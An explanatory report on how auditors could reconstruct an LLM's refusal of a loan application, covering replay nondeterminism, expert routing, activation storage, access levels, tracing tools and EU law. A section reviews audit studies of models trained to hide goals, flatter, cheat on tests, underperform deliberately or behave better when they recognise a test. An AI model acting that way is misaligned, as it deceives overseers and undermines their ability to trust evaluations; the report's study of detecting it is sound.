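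Calculating in 32 bits removed nearly all of these differences. An auditor who replays the decision in 32 bits will therefore get a stable result, but it may differ from the original decision because the lender's model probably ran in 16 bits.

On a busy server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the model. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab who call this the main reason answers vary. Karvonen and colleagues report that the same researchers ran one input through a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a fixed seed doesn't help, because it controls only the random choice of tokens.

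Thinking Machines Lab published replacement routines that give the same result at any batch size, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a widely available serving program that uses them. These routines make a replay exact only if the model, software and chip are unchanged. A lender that expects audits could use them from the start, but switching to them after a complaint won't recover the original calculation.

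The differences may be rare. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of fixed-seed queries to OpenAI's models, the answers diverged at only a small number of token positions. Unfortunately, one would expect divergence especially where the decision between "approve" and "refuse" is close.

### Replaying a mixture of experts

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to replay, because a tiny rounding difference can make the router choose a different expert. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems in one program and then passed the same text through a second. About 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. A routing log made during a replay could therefore be wrong in at least one layer for nearly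 every token. One program was built for serving models and the other for training them, so an auditor who uses the lender's own serving program should see fewer differences.

Other people's requests can also affect the routing. Karvonen and colleagues note that some models limit how many tokens an expert accepts at once, so the experts available to a token can depend on what else the server is processing. A complete explanation of the refusal might then have to include text from those requests, which the lender may have no right to share.

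As a remedy, Ma and colleagues saved the first program's expert choices and made the second program reuse them. This halved the measured difference between the two programs' probabilities, bringing it close to the difference for a dense model. Developers already do this to stabilise training, so a lender's supplier could save the same record for audits with little new engineering.

The auditor can feed the model the application together with the saved answer, which produces the activations for every token in one pass without generating the decision again. At each token, the auditor can check whether the model, with the saved seed, would have chosen the recorded token. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched, and that about 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly when a provider had used a cheaper 4-bit version of the model. A one-word decision is far too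 short for this check, so the auditor would have to include other answers that the lender's system gave at the time.

### How much there is to store

The lender could instead record the activations while the model makes each decision. Published designs show how large that record would be.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a dense model with 405 billion weights and 126 layers. Each layer has 53,248 MLP neurons, and the residual stream has 16,384 entries. Saving every neuron and the stream after each layer takes

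126 × (53,248 + 16,384) = 8,773,632 numbers per token

or about 17.5 megabytes at two bytes per number.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of its 61 layers have experts with 2,048 neurons each. Every token goes to eight of 256 experts and to one more that always runs. The other three layers are ordinary MLP layers with 18,432 neurons, a figure given in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), and the residual stream has 7,168 entries. The same kind of record takes

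58 × 9 × 2,048 + 3 × 18,432 + 61 × 7,168 = 1,561,600 numbers per token

The table also includes the much smaller Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues.

| What the lender saves | Per token | For 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, all MLP neurons and the residual stream | 17.5 MB | 17.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3, neurons in the experts that ran and the residual stream | 3.1 MB | 3.1 GB |
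| DeepSeek-V3, only the chosen experts and their shares | 1.4 KB | 1.4 MB |
| Sparse Transformer, active MLP neurons and their activations | 160 bytes | 160 KB |
| Token numbers, for any of these models | 4 bytes | 4 KB |

These estimates leave out the attention patterns, whose size grows with the square of the text's length. Llama 3 405B has 128 heads in each layer, so its patterns would add about 16 GB for 1,000 tokens and 1.6 terabytes for 10,000.

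*Miles v0.1* gives a similar figure for routing logs in practice, about 60 MB for 32,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers and eight active experts. It uses four bytes for each expert number, though one would be enough for DeepSeek-V3. *EPIC* (2026) finds that copying such records during training can still take up a lot of extra memory.

If a lender makes a million decisions a year, each 1,000 tokens long, the full record of activations for the Llama model takes 17.5 petabytes, while the token IDs take 4 GB. It therefore makes sense to save the tokens, seed, settings and routing choices for every decision, along with one copy of each version of the model (about 810 GB). The auditor can then recompute the full activations for the few disputed decisions, if the replay is accurate enough.

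### The access an auditor needs

The lender often won't have the weights, because it rents the model from a developer, and the developer may not want to share them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of access. Black-box access only lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Casper and colleagues found that recent audits of leading systems had relied mainly on black-box access. They consider this too little, because white-box access lets auditors attack the model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it.

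*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. It emphasizes that such access works on any kind of model and that the results are certain to reflect how the system really behaves. The two positions are compatible, and the lender's case shows why an auditor needs both kinds of access. The auditor has to query the deployed system to establish what it does with a changed application, and needs internal access to establish how it reaches that result.

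| Access | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Queries | Change the application and compare decisions, or estimate input scores with SHAP or LIME |
| Activations from the disputed run | See which neurons or experts were active, but not which of them mattered |
| Permission to change activations | Test a claimed path on the original model |
| Weights | Search for paths, train a substitute and repeat every test independently |
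| Training data and documentation | Check what a substitute learned from and whether it suits the case |

An auditor can do much of this without a copy of the weights. The developer could accept requests such as "set neuron 4,017 in layer 12 to its average and return the scores" and run them on its own computers. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards that would give auditors deeper access with little security risk.

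Under such an arrangement, the auditor has to trust the developer to make the requested change. As a precaution, the auditor can mix requests whose effects it already knows with the real ones. Genuine activations also don't prove where a text came from. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, run it through the model and hand over activations that match perfectly. A lender could do this with a written justification that mentions only debts. To rule this out, the lender could send a digital fingerprint of each record to a third party on the day of the decision.

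### Who builds the tracing tool

A weight-sparse model would let the auditor follow the real connections, but a lender is unlikely to use one because such models cost far too much to train and run. For a dense model, the auditor can trace the neurons directly or use a trained substitute.

Tracing neurons requires no extra training, so the auditor depends less on the developer. Arora and colleagues found compact circuits of neurons even without matched pairs of inputs, by scoring each neuron relative to zero. This is useful in a dispute over a refused application, because there may be no approved application that differs from it in only one respect.

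An auditor of an open model can use free software for a substitute. Anthropic released its tracing method in May 2025, and the announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says that the resulting graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took. The software, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), comes with transcoders for open models of up to 27 billion weights. Its default settings keep at most 7,500 features and then prune the graph to 80% of the influence, so auditors who want comparable results have to agree on the settings. They should also record where they got their copy of the software, because one version on the main public index of Python packages was built from a different repository than the one in its citation.

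For a closed commercial model, the developer would probably have to train the substitute, and it may have an interest in the result. Suppose it trains a transcoder on text that rarely mentions illness. Features for illness may never form, and the model's response to the hospital stay would end up in the error terms. The graph would show a path from the applicant's debts to the refusal, and the only hint of a problem would be a larger error. This could also happen without bad intent, if the developer just used general web text.

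The auditor can guard against this by measuring the substitute's error on applications the auditor chooses, including some that mention illness, and by comparing the graph with a path through the model's neurons. The auditor should also ask which version of the model the substitute imitates. One *circuit-tracer* demonstration uses transcoders trained on a base model to trace the version later trained to follow instructions. If a developer did the same, the graph could omit some of what the later training changed.

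### From a claim to a report

An auditor's claim about the path has to be specific enough for a test to disprove it. "The model considered his health" is too vague. A testable claim is that twelve named neurons become active when the model processes the hospital stay or the employment gap, that they raise the score of "refuse" relative to "approve", and that they do the same on other applications with signs of illness. The auditor should write the claim down before running the tests described earlier to check whether the path is real.

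In an invented example, "refuse" scored 0.8 higher than "approve" in the original run, which makes a refusal 69% likely if these are the only two options. The auditor then replaces the activations of groups of neurons with their averages over comparable applications.

| Neurons replaced | Lead of "refuse" over "approve" | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 69% |
| Illness | 0.6 | 65% |
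| Debts | 0.3 | 57% |
| Illness and debts | 0.2 | 55% |

The illness neurons raised the chance of a refusal by about four percentage points, but a refusal was the more likely outcome even without them, so the applicant and the lender were both partly right. Replacing both groups together lowers the lead by 0.6, less than the 0.7 sum of their separate effects, so those effects overlap slightly. The auditor should report the remaining 0.2 as unexplained, because it is as large as the effect of the illness neurons and could include more of the model's response to his illness.

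The report also has to give the margin of error from the replay. If replays with different batch sizes shift the lead by 0.1, an illness effect of 0.2 is only twice the numerical noise. The report should also state what access the auditor had, because, as Casper and colleagues argue, readers need to know this to interpret the results. An auditor who finds no path from illness has much better evidence with access to the weights than with only a graph prepared by the developer.

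### Whether internal tools have helped auditors so far

Most of the evidence comes from a different task, in which auditors look for a hidden habit or goal in a model without knowing what it is. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, four teams investigated a model that its trainers had secretly given a bad objective. Three teams found the objective, using learned features, the training data and the model's behaviour. The fourth team failed. It could only query the model and had neither the weights nor the training data, so the experiment can't show whether access to the weights or to the data made the difference.

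Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench* (2026). They gave each of 56 versions of a Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained it not to admit the behaviour. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator and could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

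| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus many automatically written openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat plus many automatically written prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat plus many automatically written beginnings of the model's own answers | 51.6% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's activations. White-box tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered the investigator's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

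Features from a sparse autoencoder did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when users asked about particular laws. By chatting with the models, the investigator noticed this in only one of 16 runs. With the features, it noticed in eight, because those about AI governance gave it ideas for what to ask. But with two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. In another case, the model's hidden habit was to cheat on programming tests. The features pointed to programming contests, but the investigator saw this clue and still didn't guess the habit. Sheshadri and colleagues found similar failures with other tools, which often turned up good evidence that the investigator then misread or ignored.

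Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it came out, so a more capable investigator might use internal tools better. Real hidden habits may be spread more widely through a network than those researchers add with brief extra training, which would probably make them harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which queries alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

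Developers have also used internal analysis before releasing their own models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic looked for features that responded more strongly to tests of the model's behaviour as training progressed, and found that some of them responded to fake or suspicious content. When researchers suppressed features of this kind, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that its good results depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. The researchers could hardly have learned this by querying the model.

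But finding a suspicious feature is much easier than reconstructing a decision. In the Anthropic example, the researchers showed that a type of feature affected behaviour across many tests, but they didn't have to show how it affected any one answer or what else contributed. None of the white-box tools in *AuditBench* traces a path to an output either. In the refused applicant's case, an auditor might similarly find that an illness feature was active and that suppressing it usually makes the model more lenient. This would justify an investigation, but the auditor would still have to show that the feature mattered in his case. More generally, *Understanding AI from the Inside* says it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the important failures that testing from outside misses.

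### What the law asks for

European law has rules about recording and explaining automated decisions, but the main ones don't require an internal trace.

The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor the system. It doesn't mention activations, so a record of inputs, outputs, times and errors seems to be enough for a lender. Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it properly. The developer's instructions must cover, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but the article doesn't specify what kind. Amendments in 2026 postponed both duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated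 products.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The lender has to explain the role the system played and the "main elements of the decision". A lender could do this by describing how staff use the model's output and which facts about the applicant counted most. The article doesn't require the lender to say which parts of the network processed those facts.

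The EU's Court of Justice came closer to the question in its February 2025 ruling in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. EU data protection law entitled her to meaningful information about the logic involved, and the court held that this allowed her to demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

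The court said that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. A full log of activations would fail this standard, even though the words "actually applied" could be read as requiring a faithful trace. The court suggested that telling the customer the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough, and a lender can find that out with queries alone.

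A trace could still be useful evidence in a dispute over whether the lender's explanation is true. The court held that a company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. An auditor working for that authority could use a trace to check the company's account. But the AI Act requires lenders to keep their logs for only six months unless other rules set a different period, and Articles 12, 13 and 86 don't require anyone to keep the weights of a model the lender has stopped using. If the applicant complains a year later, the logs and weights needed to replay the decision may be gone.
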